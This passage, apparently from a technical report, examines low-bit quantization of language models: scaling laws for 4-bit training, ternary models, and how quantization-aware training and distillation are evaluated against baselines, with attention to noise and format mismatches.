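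NVIDIA also rounded more than the Capybara runs did. The Capybara runs rounded the weights, and rounded the activations only in the backward pass, because that did the least harm. NVIDIA rounded every input to the matrix multiplications in most linear layers. To protect the run, it left 16% of the linear layers in bfloat16, used stochastic rounding for the gradients, and mixed gradient values with one another before rounding to spread out outliers. Removing any one of these protections partway through training made the loss worse. The Capybara law therefore describes one way of training in 4 bits, which later methods have improved on. Its forecast also extended 100 times beyond the data it was fitted to.

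The 4-bit constants of Kumar and colleagues are also out of date. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a model with 430 million weights on 12.8 billion tokens, both within the range that Kumar and colleagues tested. The loss was 3.245 in bfloat16 and 3.280 with the best NVFP4 recipe, an increase of 0.035. The constants in the table, even without the factor for the cache, predict an increase of about 0.24. One likely reason is that Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for each tensor of activations, so one outlier could reduce the precision of the whole tensor, while in NVFP4 an outlier affects only its block of 16 values. Kumar and colleagues had warned that their constants would not carry over to other setups and that the trends were the real finding.

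### Does more training make rounding more harmful?

Kumar and colleagues also rounded their trained models afterwards, using GPTQ, and measured how much the loss rose. For models trained in 16-bit precision, they fitted the damage with

C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59),

where C is a constant and P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as much training data multiplies it by 3.2, and ten times as many weights divide it by 2.2. Since extra data lowers the second term of the loss by less and less, there comes a point at which more training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this in a small model with a very high ratio of tokens to weights. Models that they had trained in low precision lost less when rounded further.

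Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached the same conclusion from different models. They took snapshots of six Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion weights, at 20 points during training, and rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their fitted damage is

0.017 × D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.5).

The exponent for data is almost the same as in the law of Kumar and colleagues. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9. They suggest that a model's weights still move a lot early in training, so a rounding error is no larger than the changes training is already making. Late in training the weights change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding changes them by more than that.

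Ouyang and colleagues extrapolated this to much longer training. They predicted that rounding a model with 7 billion weights to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.2 after 4.5 trillion training tokens and by 0.5 after 18 trillion. A model with 70 billion weights would reach the same increases after 17 and 70 trillion tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, they predicted severe damage from rounding to 2 or 3 bits.

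Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tested the idea on snapshots of open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens, after which the rate fell to a low value. The damage from quantization stayed roughly constant between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, although by both formulas it should have more than tripled. It then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

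In the small runs of Kumar and colleagues, the learning rate followed a cosine curve that fell throughout training, so a run on more data also had a different learning-rate history. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the effects of data and learning rate. They trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant rate and lowered the rate after 12, 28, 46, 64, 82 or 100 billion tokens. The damage from 4-bit rounding was about the same in all six cases. They reproduced the original trend with a cosine schedule. With a constant rate followed by a decay, damage grew more slowly with data for a model of 70 million weights and stayed stable for one of 160 million, while the loss before rounding was lower in some cases. Kumar and colleagues had also checked a linear decay, but that too lowers the rate throughout training.

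The forecasts for 100 trillion tokens therefore rest on a trend that comes partly from the learning-rate schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that developers can reduce the damage by keeping the learning rate higher or by averaging the weights of several runs. For the three larger OLMo 2 models, the averaged model lost less from 3-bit rounding than any of the models that went into the average. After SmolLM3's pretraining, training on longer texts made the model easier to round, and a later phase of training on reasoning made it much harder.

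The finding that larger models tolerate lower bit widths has held up better. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also finds this, though it mainly concerns how to divide a training budget between full precision and QAT. But size and bit width alone do not determine how much accuracy a model loses. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports losses from almost none to severe at the same bit width, depending on model size, the rounding method and the kind of task.

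### Do larger budgets need more bits?

Kim and colleagues challenge the claim that the best training precision is the same at every budget. Their starting point is the kind of cycle that appeared in the example of QAT with two weights, where the rounded weights kept returning to a bad setting however long training went on. More data does not remove such an error, and neither does a larger model. Their law is

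L = (A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E.

Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of weights through ρ_N, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens through ρ_D. The constants ε_f and ε_b are forward and backward errors that do not shrink with scale.

They fitted the law to 375 runs of their own, on models of 280 to 910 million weights, and to 84 published runs. The law then predicted the loss of larger models or longer runs left out of the fit, with squared errors 1.6 to 11 times smaller than those of the best earlier law. The forward error term accounted for most of the improvement. Removing it tripled the typical squared error, while removing the backward term raised it by only 9%.

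As the budget grows, the first part of the formula shrinks and the constant errors make up more of the total, so the best precision rises. Suppose NVFP4 trains three times as fast as bfloat16, and MXFP8, a float8 format with one scale for every 32 values, trains 1.8 times as fast. Under the law, float8 is then best in the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations, and in both passes above about 5 × 10²². The backward pass can stay in 4 bits at larger budgets because it accounts for two thirds of the computation and its constant error is about half that of the forward pass.

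By this standard NVIDIA should not have trained its 12-billion-weight model in NVFP4, because that run took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. The largest run behind the law took about 2 × 10²⁰, so the recommendation is a long extrapolation. It is also meant to minimize loss, but a slightly higher loss may not matter for the tasks people use a model for. NVIDIA tested this on a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, by switching all the numbers to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens and continuing to 20.6 trillion (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). The loss improved, but no measure of task accuracy improved consistently, so NVIDIA released the version trained in NVFP4 throughout.

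### How developers train in 8 and 4 bits

Float8 pretraining, which Kumar and colleagues recommended, is now widely adopted, according to *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026). *FP8-RL* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first successful use of float8 training at industrial scale. DeepSeek used E4M3 for the matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes, although Micikevicius and colleagues had recommended E5M2 for gradients because of its wider range. DeepSeek also gave each 128-by-128 block of weights and each run of 128 activations its own scale, and such small blocks reduce the need for range.

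NVIDIA's 4-bit pretraining runs are the best documented. After the model with 12 billion weights, NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3 family, which combines attention layers with recurrent Mamba layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the format, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the largest model, which has 108 layers.

| Run | Numbers in NVFP4 | Numbers in higher precision | Compared with | Result |
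|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | weights, activations and gradients in 84% of linear layers | remaining linear layers, attention products, embeddings, stored weights | a complete float8 run | loss about 1.5% higher, mixed differences on tasks |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | the same quantities in most layers | about the last 15% of the network, and other sensitive layers | a float8 continuation from 19 trillion tokens | higher loss, similar task accuracy |
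| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | the same quantities in most layers | last 16 layers, attention projections, Mamba outputs, embeddings | stretches of training in bfloat16 | training loss less than 0.4% higher on average |

Only the first row compares two complete runs. In the other two, the high-precision version starts from weights already trained in NVFP4, so the comparison doesn't measure how the model would have performed if it had also been trained on the earlier trillions of tokens in high precision. NVIDIA treats this version as a proxy for a full high-precision run because, in earlier work, switching to bfloat16 closed most of the gap in loss.

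The 12-billion-weight models trained in NVFP4 and float8 scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at 62.58% and 62.62%. The NVFP4 model scored 3.2 points higher on school mathematics problems and 2.5 and 3.2 points lower on two programming tests, though NVIDIA suspects noise in the programming results. NVIDIA ran both models in bfloat16 for these tests, so the scores measure the effect of training in 4 bits, not of running the model in 4 bits.

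Some layers cannot yet be trained in 4 bits. Training the 12-billion-weight model diverged when NVIDIA put every linear layer in NVFP4, and the last few layers were responsible. Kim and colleagues found that the first and last blocks also matter most for the backward pass. With half of the blocks in NVFP4 and the rest in float8, keeping the first and last blocks in float8 left 33% of the loss gap between the two formats, while keeping the middle blocks in float8 left 71%. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) puts every transformer block and part of the attention calculation in NVFP4. Three of the attention products remain in bfloat16, because rounding the inputs to two of them caused much larger errors. That work simulated 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware, which made training slower.

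### Open models released in 4 bits

Some developers also release their models in 4-bit form. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the released NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3.5 Super with a bfloat16 version on thirteen measures. The NVFP4 version was worse on seven, better on four and equal on two, and it was 0.15 points worse on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | bfloat16 | NVFP4 |
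|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.20% | 52.20% |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 17.19% | 19.09% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 76.45% | 75.38% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 17.47% | 16.35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 24.44% | 22.05% |

Noisy tests would produce changes of one or two points in either direction even if rounding had little effect. The drop on factual recall is also small, but Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements of stored facts give a reason to look for this kind of loss.

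DeepSeek used QAT for the 4-bit weights of its V4 model, a mixture of experts that passes each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the 4-bit format for the weights of these networks. In the training phase after pretraining, DeepSeek rounds float32 latent weights to E2M1, then converts the result to E4M3 for the calculation. The conversion loses nothing because E4M3 has more exponent and mantissa bits. When the model generates text for reinforcement learning, it uses the 4-bit weights directly, so the training text comes from the same rounded model that users will run.

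### Ternary language models

The most extreme models have weights of −1, 0 and 1 from the start of training. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced one such model, BitNet b1.58, which has 8-bit activations and trains with latent weights. They compared it with 16-bit LLaMA-style models of the same size. BitNet's perplexity was higher with 700 million weights (12.87 against 12.33) but slightly lower with 3 billion (9.91 against 10.04).

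The law of Kumar and colleagues predicts worse results. At 1.58 bits the factor for weights is 0.25, so a ternary model should need about four times as many weights. With their constants, the predicted perplexity is about 19% higher at 700 million weights and 9% higher at 3 billion, but the measured perplexity was 4% higher and 1% lower. This calculation extends the formula below 3 bits, the lowest training precision they tested. They also point out that BitNet uses a modified architecture and its own schedules for the learning rate and weight decay, chosen to keep ternary training stable, whereas they held the architecture fixed. BitNet rounds the weights much more than the activations, which fits their finding that, of the three quantities they rounded, the weights were the easiest to keep in low precision.

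In 2025 Microsoft released a successor, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, with about 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens. That is roughly 2,000 tokens per weight, similar to Llama-3-8B and far more than in the first BitNet experiments. Microsoft compared the model with open full-precision models of similar size from other developers, but those were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of precision. A direct test would need a 16-bit model with the same architecture, data and number of tokens.

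Research on how such models scale still uses effective size. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a scaling law to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights trained with QAT on 8 to 50 billion tokens. The law converts the average number of bits per weight, including the bits for the scales, into a fraction of the full-precision size. This fraction levels off as bits are added.

### Fewer effective parameters does not mean less expressive power

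Kumar and colleagues calculate a network's "effective parameters" from its loss after training, as the number of 16-bit weights that would have given the same loss. Anything that raises the loss lowers this count, including a poor training method. The laws therefore do not measure whether rounding reduces the functions the network can compute, although the term suggests that it does.

In three runs by Kim and colleagues, the forward pass stayed in bfloat16 and only the backward pass used NVFP4, with a different rounding method in each run. The three networks can compute exactly the same functions as the bfloat16 baseline, because the backward pass is only used in training, but their losses were 0.32%, 0.36% and 0.72% higher. With the constants of Kumar and colleagues, the largest increase, 0.023 in absolute terms, is equivalent to the effect of losing 18% of the weights.

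The Capybara law also supports this point. When it is rewritten in terms of an effective count, the count falls as the number of training tokens grows, even though the functions a network can compute do not depend on how long it is trained.

Reducing the effective number of weights is only one of several ways to model the loss. Kumar and colleagues also tried reducing the effective amount of data instead. On held-out runs, the version with fewer effective weights explained 82% of the variation in loss, the version with less effective data explained 74%, and a version with separate reductions for both explained 84%. They chose the first version because it was simple. The linear-regression theory of Zhang and colleagues includes both effects.

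Kim and colleagues separate the two questions by defining a capacity gap and an optimization gap. The capacity gap is the difference between the best loss that any low-bit weights could reach and the lowest loss possible for models of any size. The optimization gap is the difference between the loss that training actually reaches and that best low-bit loss. For example, a model might have a single weight w that must be a whole number, with loss (w − 1/4)². The best choice is 0, with a loss of 1/16, so the capacity gap is 1/16. Training with latent weights cycles w through 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average loss of 3/16, so the optimization gap is 1/8. Two thirds of the loss therefore comes from training, even though w is at its best value three quarters of the time.

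Nobody has measured a language model's capacity gap, because nobody knows its best low-bit weights. Kim and colleagues estimate the effect of rounding on capacity through ρ_N, but they fit ρ_N to the losses of trained models too, so it could include errors from training that happen to shrink as models grow.

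## How quantization-aware training is evaluated

Someone who reports a QAT result claims that training with simulated rounding produced a better low-bit model than some alternative would have, or one nearly as good as a high-precision model. The verdict can depend on the alternative, called the baseline. Four baselines answer different questions:

- The same model in full precision shows how much accuracy the low-bit version gives up.
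- The same model after good post-training quantization (PTQ) shows whether QAT was worth its cost, since PTQ produces a file of the same size with little or no training.
- A smaller full-precision model that takes up the same memory shows whether many coarse weights use the memory better than a few precise ones.
- A full-precision model given the same extra training shows how much of a gain comes from the additional training and has nothing to do with rounding.

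### One model against several baselines

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes in both bfloat16 and 4 bits, so one set of results allows most of these comparisons. They scored each model by its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. Their largest model, with 1.49 billion weights, scored 66.82% when trained with 4-bit QAT.

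| Baseline | Baseline's score | Result for 4-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in bfloat16 | 67.93% | 1.11 points worse |
| Same model, rounded to 4 bits after training | 62.51% | 4.31 points better |
| Smaller bfloat16 model, 477 million weights | 60.39% | 6.43 points better |

The smaller model needs about 0.95 gigabytes. The QAT model needs about 0.74 gigabytes if every weight takes 4 bits, or 0.86 if the table that converts tokens to vectors stays in 16 bits, so it performs better with slightly less memory. It also has three times as many weights and was trained on three times as many tokens, so its training took about nine times as much compute. The equal-memory result is useful to someone limited by a phone's memory, but not to someone limited by training compute.

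The comparison with PTQ favors QAT. For PTQ, Vlassis and colleagues used the simplest kind of rounding, with one scale per row set by the row's largest entry. Their QAT method first mixes the entries of each row to spread out outliers, then picks the clipping point that minimizes the rounding error. Part of the 4.31 points may come from better rounding rather than training. They also chose the PTQ checkpoint to match the loss of models trained in other ways, so it may not be the one that scored 67.93%.

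The first row of the table compares models with equal amounts of training, because the 4-bit model was trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens, as many as the bfloat16 model. More often, developers apply QAT to a finished model, which gives the low-bit version extra training that the full-precision version never had. A fair comparison then needs a separate full-precision run with the same extra training. Li, Ma and Cui's test on image classifiers, described earlier, included one.

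### The optimizer changes the ranking

Vlassis and colleagues varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They compared AdamW, the standard choice, with the newer Muon and Shampoo. The table gives each optimizer's scores for the largest model.

| Optimizer | bfloat16 | Rounded after training | 4-bit QAT | Gain of QAT over rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.93% | 62.51% | 66.82% | 4.31 points |
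| Muon | 69.19% | 47.75% | 67.08% | 19.33 points |
| Shampoo | 68.16% | 63.88% | 67.34% | 3.46 points |

Muon performs best in bfloat16, but Shampoo performs best under QAT. The apparent benefit of the same QAT method ranges from 3 to 19 points depending on the optimizer, mostly because models trained with Muon degrade so much under plain rounding.

Vlassis and colleagues followed the rounding error from layer to layer and found that most of the error at any layer came from earlier layers, and that the network had amplified it. The relative error at the last layer predicted accuracy after rounding well. Damage from rounding is usually attributed to outliers in the activations, but the ratio of the largest activation to the median one did not predict accuracy at all, and models trained with Muon had the smallest outliers by this measure.

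The change of leader under QAT is less certain. Shampoo beats Muon by only 0.26 points, and the study reports a single score for each combination, without repeated seeds. The three tests have about 14,000 questions in total, and the choice of questions alone gives the average score a standard error of about half a point. Some of that error cancels in the comparison because both models answer the same questions. Shampoo also has the lower loss on held-out text, at 2.640 against 2.651.

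*Beyond Outliers* reports in its abstract that Shampoo loses the least accuracy, and in its text that this holds at almost all model sizes. In its figures, Shampoo loses the least at the three largest of six sizes, AdamW at the two smallest, and SOAP, another optimizer, at the remaining size.

### How much of the budget QAT should get

QAT usually follows a period of full-precision training, and the timing of the switch affects how good QAT looks. In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026) varied the share of training tokens used for QAT while keeping the total fixed, so the runs used equal compute apart from a small overhead for simulating the rounding. They fitted a formula to 757 QAT runs on models with 86 to 759 million weights, at 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits, and then checked its predictions on a model with 2.2 billion weights.

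Too little QAT leaves the weights poorly adapted to the grid. Too much replaces accurate gradients with the approximate ones of the straight-through estimator. The best share depends on S, the total number of training tokens divided by the size of the quantized model in bytes, roughly as

share = e^(−6.73 / ln S).

An earlier study recommended a 10% share for QAT. The formula gives 10% only when S is about 19, or about nine tokens per weight at 4 bits. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives the following shares.

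| Bits per weight | 20 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 39% |
| 4 | 16% | 41% |
| 1 | 27% | 47% |

These figures are rough, because the formula misses the best share in the experiments by 9 percentage points on average. At 6 bits, such a miss makes little difference. At 1 bit, a developer who always uses QAT for 10% of training may need twice as many tokens to reach the same loss. MobileLLM-Pro, a model with about a billion weights, used QAT for about 5% of its training, while the formula suggests more than 40%. The short phase may have done little harm, because the loss is fairly flat around the best share at 4 bits and above, but a poor result from it would be weak evidence against QAT itself.

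Dremov and colleagues also used their fitted law to compare models of equal memory. Half a gigabyte holds a billion 4-bit weights or four billion 1-bit weights. The larger model needs four times as much compute per training token, so when compute is limited it sees too little data. As training compute grows, the best choice moves towards more weights with fewer bits each. The result of an equal-memory comparison at one level of training compute may therefore not hold at another.

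The learning-rate schedule also affects the results of QAT. Developers normally lower the learning rate at the end of full-precision training and then raise it again for QAT. Dremov and colleagues suspected that rounding erases many of the tiny updates from the end of the first phase, so they started QAT before the decay and lowered the rate only once. For a 4-bit model with 425 million weights and 96 billion training tokens, perplexity fell only from 12.62 to 12.54, but they estimate that reaching 12.54 with the usual schedule would have taken about 14% more tokens. Results at 1 and 2 bits were mixed.

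### Loss, divergence and flipped answers

Loss and perplexity average over many tokens, so a quantized model can match the original's loss and still behave differently. Suppose two questions have two possible answers each. The original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on the other, while the quantized model gives it 0.4 and 0.9. Both models have an average loss of 0.51 and get one question right, but they give different answers to both questions.

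The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects this. For each token it adds up p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original model's probability and q is the quantized model's. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. In the example it averages 0.65.

NVIDIA measured both quantities on Llama Nemotron Super, a language model with 49 billion weights, in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. They trained 4-bit versions in two ways. Ordinary QAT trained the model to predict the next token in a training text. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) simulated the same rounding but trained the model to match the original model's probabilities by minimizing the KL divergence.

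| Version | Loss on held-out text | KL divergence from the original | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 original | 0.408 | 0 | 46.0% |
| 4-bit, QAT | 0.408 | 0.311 | 41.5% |
| 4-bit, QAD | 0.416 | 0.004 | 45.6% |

Quantization-aware training (QAT) fully recovered the original model's loss, and quantization-aware distillation (QAD) did slightly worse. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, QAD came much closer to the original, so the divergence was a better guide than the loss in this case. However, any departure from the original raises the divergence, even an improvement, and a low average can hide a few tokens where the models disagree completely.

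Another measure is the share of answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a 4-bit model gets 40 questions wrong that the original got right on a 1,000-question test, and 35 right that the original got wrong, its accuracy falls by half a point but 7.5% of its answers flip. Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that compressed models often show many flips even when their accuracy is close to the original's, and that the share of flips correlates well with the KL divergence. A user who has tested a product built on the original model may care more about the 40 new errors than about the overall accuracy.

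Flip counts also help to separate real changes from chance. If each of the 75 flips were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the difference between losses and gains would typically be about √75, or 9, so a difference of 5 is no evidence that the 4-bit model is worse. When models sample their answers at random, however, the original model's results also flip between runs. If it solves a problem half the time, one of two attempts will succeed and the other fail half the time. An evaluator therefore has to compare the quantized model's flip rate with the rate between runs of the original.

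### Long answers

Loss and KL divergence are normally computed on existing text. After each prediction the model receives the correct next token, so its mistakes don't accumulate. When it writes its own answer, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. If the 4-bit model would choose a different token from the original at one position in a thousand, the chance that a 5,000-token answer comes out identical is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Most of the differences may be harmless, such as a synonym, but one wrong digit in a long calculation can make the rest wrong.

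An evaluation limited to short answers would have missed most of the loss in performance when Llama Nemotron Super was rounded to 4 bits without further training. Its score on following instructions fell only from 87.5% to 86.9%. Its score fell from 95.8% to 91.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 46.0% to 32.3% on AIME 2025, where models usually write long chains of reasoning.

### Noise, seeds and picking the best checkpoint

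AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. For a model that scores around 46%, one attempt at each problem gives a standard error of about 9 points, which is too large for comparing two versions of a model. NVIDIA ran each of these models 48 times on every problem, which reduces the error from random sampling to at most 1.3 points. The 4.1-point difference between QAD and QAT is then about twice its standard error, while the 0.4-point difference between QAD and the original could easily be chance. The repeated attempts still cover only 30 problems, and a different set of problems could favor a different model.

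Repeated answers from one trained model don't show how much scores vary between training runs. A second run with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the data, would give slightly different weights and scores. Developers need to repeat the training to measure how much of the difference between two methods is due to chance, but few pay to do this with large models.

Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark scores and then reporting those scores can bias the result upward. In the QAD experiments, NVIDIA took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and reported the one with the best benchmark average. If all ten were equally good and their measured averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about 1.5 points better than it was. QAT and QAD both had this advantage, so it matters less for comparing them. The original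 model and the version rounded without training had only one checkpoint each, so QAD's reported gains over simple rounding are probably a little too large. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of benchmarks and reporting scores on another would avoid this bias.

### Distillation instead of labels

QAD's advantage over QAT is largest for models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of imitating given ones. AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-weight model, scores 63.5% on AIME 2025 in bfloat16 and 58.7% after plain rounding to 4 bits. The 4-bit model scores 46.1% with QAT and 62.0% with QAD.

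NVIDIA trained one version with quantization-aware training (QAT) and another with quantization-aware distillation (QAD), both on texts from an earlier stage of the model's training, before reinforcement learning. The QAT version learned to imitate those texts and lost some of what the model had learned since, while the QAD version learned to match the current model's probabilities on them. Both methods simulate the same rounding, so QAT's failure came from its training target and isn't evidence that 4-bit weights can't hold the skill. On a vision-language model with a single stage of fine-tuning, QAT did about as well as QAD.

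Distillation can work even when the training text doesn't match the task. The 4-bit AceReason scored 62.0% on AIME 2025 after training only on computer code, and 60.0% after training on random tokens, which is slightly better than plain rounding. The original model's probabilities evidently carry much of the useful information, whatever the text.

When quantization-aware training (QAT) distills from the model's own full-precision version, it needs no separate control for extra training. The same training would leave the full-precision version's weights unchanged, because its divergence from itself is zero and so is the gradient. The full-precision original is therefore both the ceiling and the fair comparison. It is neither when QAT uses new labels or distills from a different model.

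### Two releases

NVIDIA (2026) used QAD for the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a language model with about 30 billion weights, released in August 2026. Engineers rounded the bfloat16 model, then trained the rounded copy to match the original's probabilities. The 4-bit version takes up 22 gigabytes instead of 66, and NVIDIA reports up to four times the throughput.

To separate the effect of QAD from the effect of the format, NVIDIA compared versions of the same size, 21.19 gigabytes, before and after QAD. It measured recovery, the 4-bit model's score as a share of the bfloat16 model's. QAD raised the median recovery from 96.33% to 99.72% on one intermediate checkpoint and from 95.84% to 98.53% on another. For the final release, NVIDIA was more cautious about which parts of the model to round, and PTQ alone reached 99.24%, so much of the final model's recovery came from choosing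 what to leave in higher precision. QAD still improved some agentic tests, including one on command-line tasks and one on fixing software bugs in several programming languages.

A median can hide the worst results. For the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, the five scores in the previous section give a median recovery of 99%, but the quantized model succeeds a tenth less often at command-line work. The recovery figures for Lightning also can't show how well a 22-gigabyte bfloat16 model, with about 11 billion weights, would have done.

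Google released QAT versions of its open Gemma 4 models in June 2026. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) describes the benefits as lower memory requirements and better performance on devices such as phones and laptops. A PTQ file in the same format would be just as small and fast, so the case for QAT depends on whether its answers are better at the same size.

In April 2025, Google reported that about 5,000 steps of QAT on the earlier Gemma 3, with the unrounded model's probabilities as the target, had cut the rise in perplexity from 4-bit rounding by 54%. This compares QAT with PTQ on a single measure. It also doesn't give the size of the remaining penalty, because a 54% cut could take it from 2 points to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.09. And it isn't enough for someone with 14 gigabytes of memory to choose between the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights at 4 bits and the one with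 12 billion at 8 bits.

### Simulated rounding has to match deployed rounding

Google measured that perplexity in llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers, using the 4-bit format the program would load. The format matters because QAT adapts the weights to one particular grid. Users often convert a released checkpoint to another program's format, which can undo the benefit.

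In the earlier QAT run with two weights, the unit should output 0.8. The latent weights ended at 0.57 and 0.47, which round to 1 and 0 on the grid of whole numbers and give a loss of 0.02. Suppose another program rounds to multiples of 0.75 instead. Both latent weights now round to 0.75, so the output is 1.5 and the loss is 0.245. QAT made the model much worse for this program, because the weights from before QAT, 0.45 and 0.35, would have rounded to 0.75 and 0, with a loss of about 0.001.

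A developer can instead publish the rounded weights in a 16-bit format. The converter then reproduces them exactly if its grid contains them. The unit in the first section had int4 weights of 0.9, −0.257 and 0.386, all multiples of 0.9/7. A converter that uses all sixteen int4 values may set the step to 0.9/8, which keeps 0.9 but changes −0.257 to −0.225 and 0.386 to 0.338. The resulting file is still called int4, but its weights have gone through a second rounding that QAT did not simulate.

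Similar mismatches arise if training uses one scale for every 32 weights and the program uses one for each row, or if the program also rounds activations or the attention cache. The scales can also change during training. For Lightning, NVIDIA's QAD recomputes the scales as the weights change if the initial rounding set each scale by the largest weight, and keeps them fixed if the initial rounding chose them to minimize the squared error. Whichever rule a developer uses, the reported scores should come from the converted file running in the program that users will run.

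### A 4-bit model that beat its 16-bit source

In August 2026 Multiverse Computing announced a 4-bit model that "outperforms its full-precision original", in the words of a blog post listed in Plushcap's *Quantization-Aware Healing*. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Quantization-Aware Healing*. They removed half the weights of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and trained the remaining 60 billion in bfloat16 to match the 120B model's probabilities. Then they rounded the result to a 4-bit format and trained it for 400 steps to match the 120B model again, with the rounding simulated.

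The 4-bit model equaled or beat the bfloat16 model with 60 billion weights on seven of nine benchmarks. The "original" in the title refers to this bfloat16 model. The true original is the 120B model, which already stores most of its weights in 4 bits and did better than both on the tests below. The memory figures are estimated from the number of weights.

| | 120B original, mostly 4-bit | 60B, bfloat16 | 60B, 4-bit |
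|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | about 60 GB | about 120 GB | about 30 GB |
| AA-LCR (questions on long documents) | 50.0% | 35.3% | 42.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 78.0% | 74.0% | 73.8% |

The bfloat16 model is a weak baseline because anyone with enough memory to run it could instead run the 120B model, which takes half the memory and scores higher. It is more useful to compare the two 4-bit models, where the smaller one takes half the memory of the other and scores about 4 points lower on two of these tests and 7 points lower on the third.

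The extra training also confounds the comparison with the bfloat16 model. The 4-bit model had 400 steps of distillation, on up to 0.8 billion tokens, that the bfloat16 model didn't have. Unlike in NVIDIA's QAD, this training could have improved the bfloat16 model too, because that model's probabilities still differed from its teacher's. Ryskulov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show 4-bit numbers to be better, and attribute the gain to the second round of distillation. To measure how much the rounding itself hurt the model, they would have to give the bfloat16 model the same 400 steps.

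They also argue that the 120B model is a better teacher than the 60B bfloat16 model, but they did not test the alternative. In an experiment from NVIDIA's QAD work, the smaller teacher did better. NVIDIA had made its Nemotron Nano model with 9 billion weights by pruning one with 12 billion, and it tried both as teachers for the 4-bit version. The student of the 9-billion-weight model scored 71.5% on AIME 2025, and the student of the larger one scored 69.8%. NVIDIA suggests that matching a different model takes more training data, so the larger teacher might still produce the better student with a longer training run.

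Several of the margins are also within the noise. Ryskulov and colleagues report single runs, and the gain of 5.6 points on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems. Two tables in the paper give different scores for the same 120B model on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 69.0% and 72.7%, so the 4-bit model's score of 67.4% could be 1.6 or 5.3 points lower.

How distillation compares with ordinary QAT on a model with 9 billion weights depends on when training stops. Distillation reached its best average score, 54.9%, after about 100 steps and stayed within two points of it. QAT nearly matched that score, reaching 54.6% after 700 steps, but fell to about 36% by step 1,200. The practical advantage of distillation here is that a developer does not have to stop training at the right moment.

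Mohammadi (2026), in *Fixing Quantization with Lightweight Adapters*, added small trainable components to quantized image and language models and trained them on both labeled data and the original models' outputs. Some of the quantized models became more accurate than their float32 versions. They may have learned more about the task from the labels, so testing whether rounding helped would require adding the same components to the float32 models and training those on the same data.

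## Whether expressivity limits explain failures of deployed models

A deployed low-bit model can do worse than its full-precision original for three reasons. There may be no network of that size and format that can do the task. Such a network may exist, but training or rounding did not find it. Or the evaluation may not have matched the deployment, so failures were missed or overstated. Only the first is a limit on expressive power, but all three can produce the same benchmark score.

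Earlier sections contain an example of each. One model stored too many facts to be compressed below 2 bits per weight. Plain rounding gave one unit a worse setting than another available on the same grid. QAT weights did badly in a program that used a different grid.

### Where low-bit models lose the most

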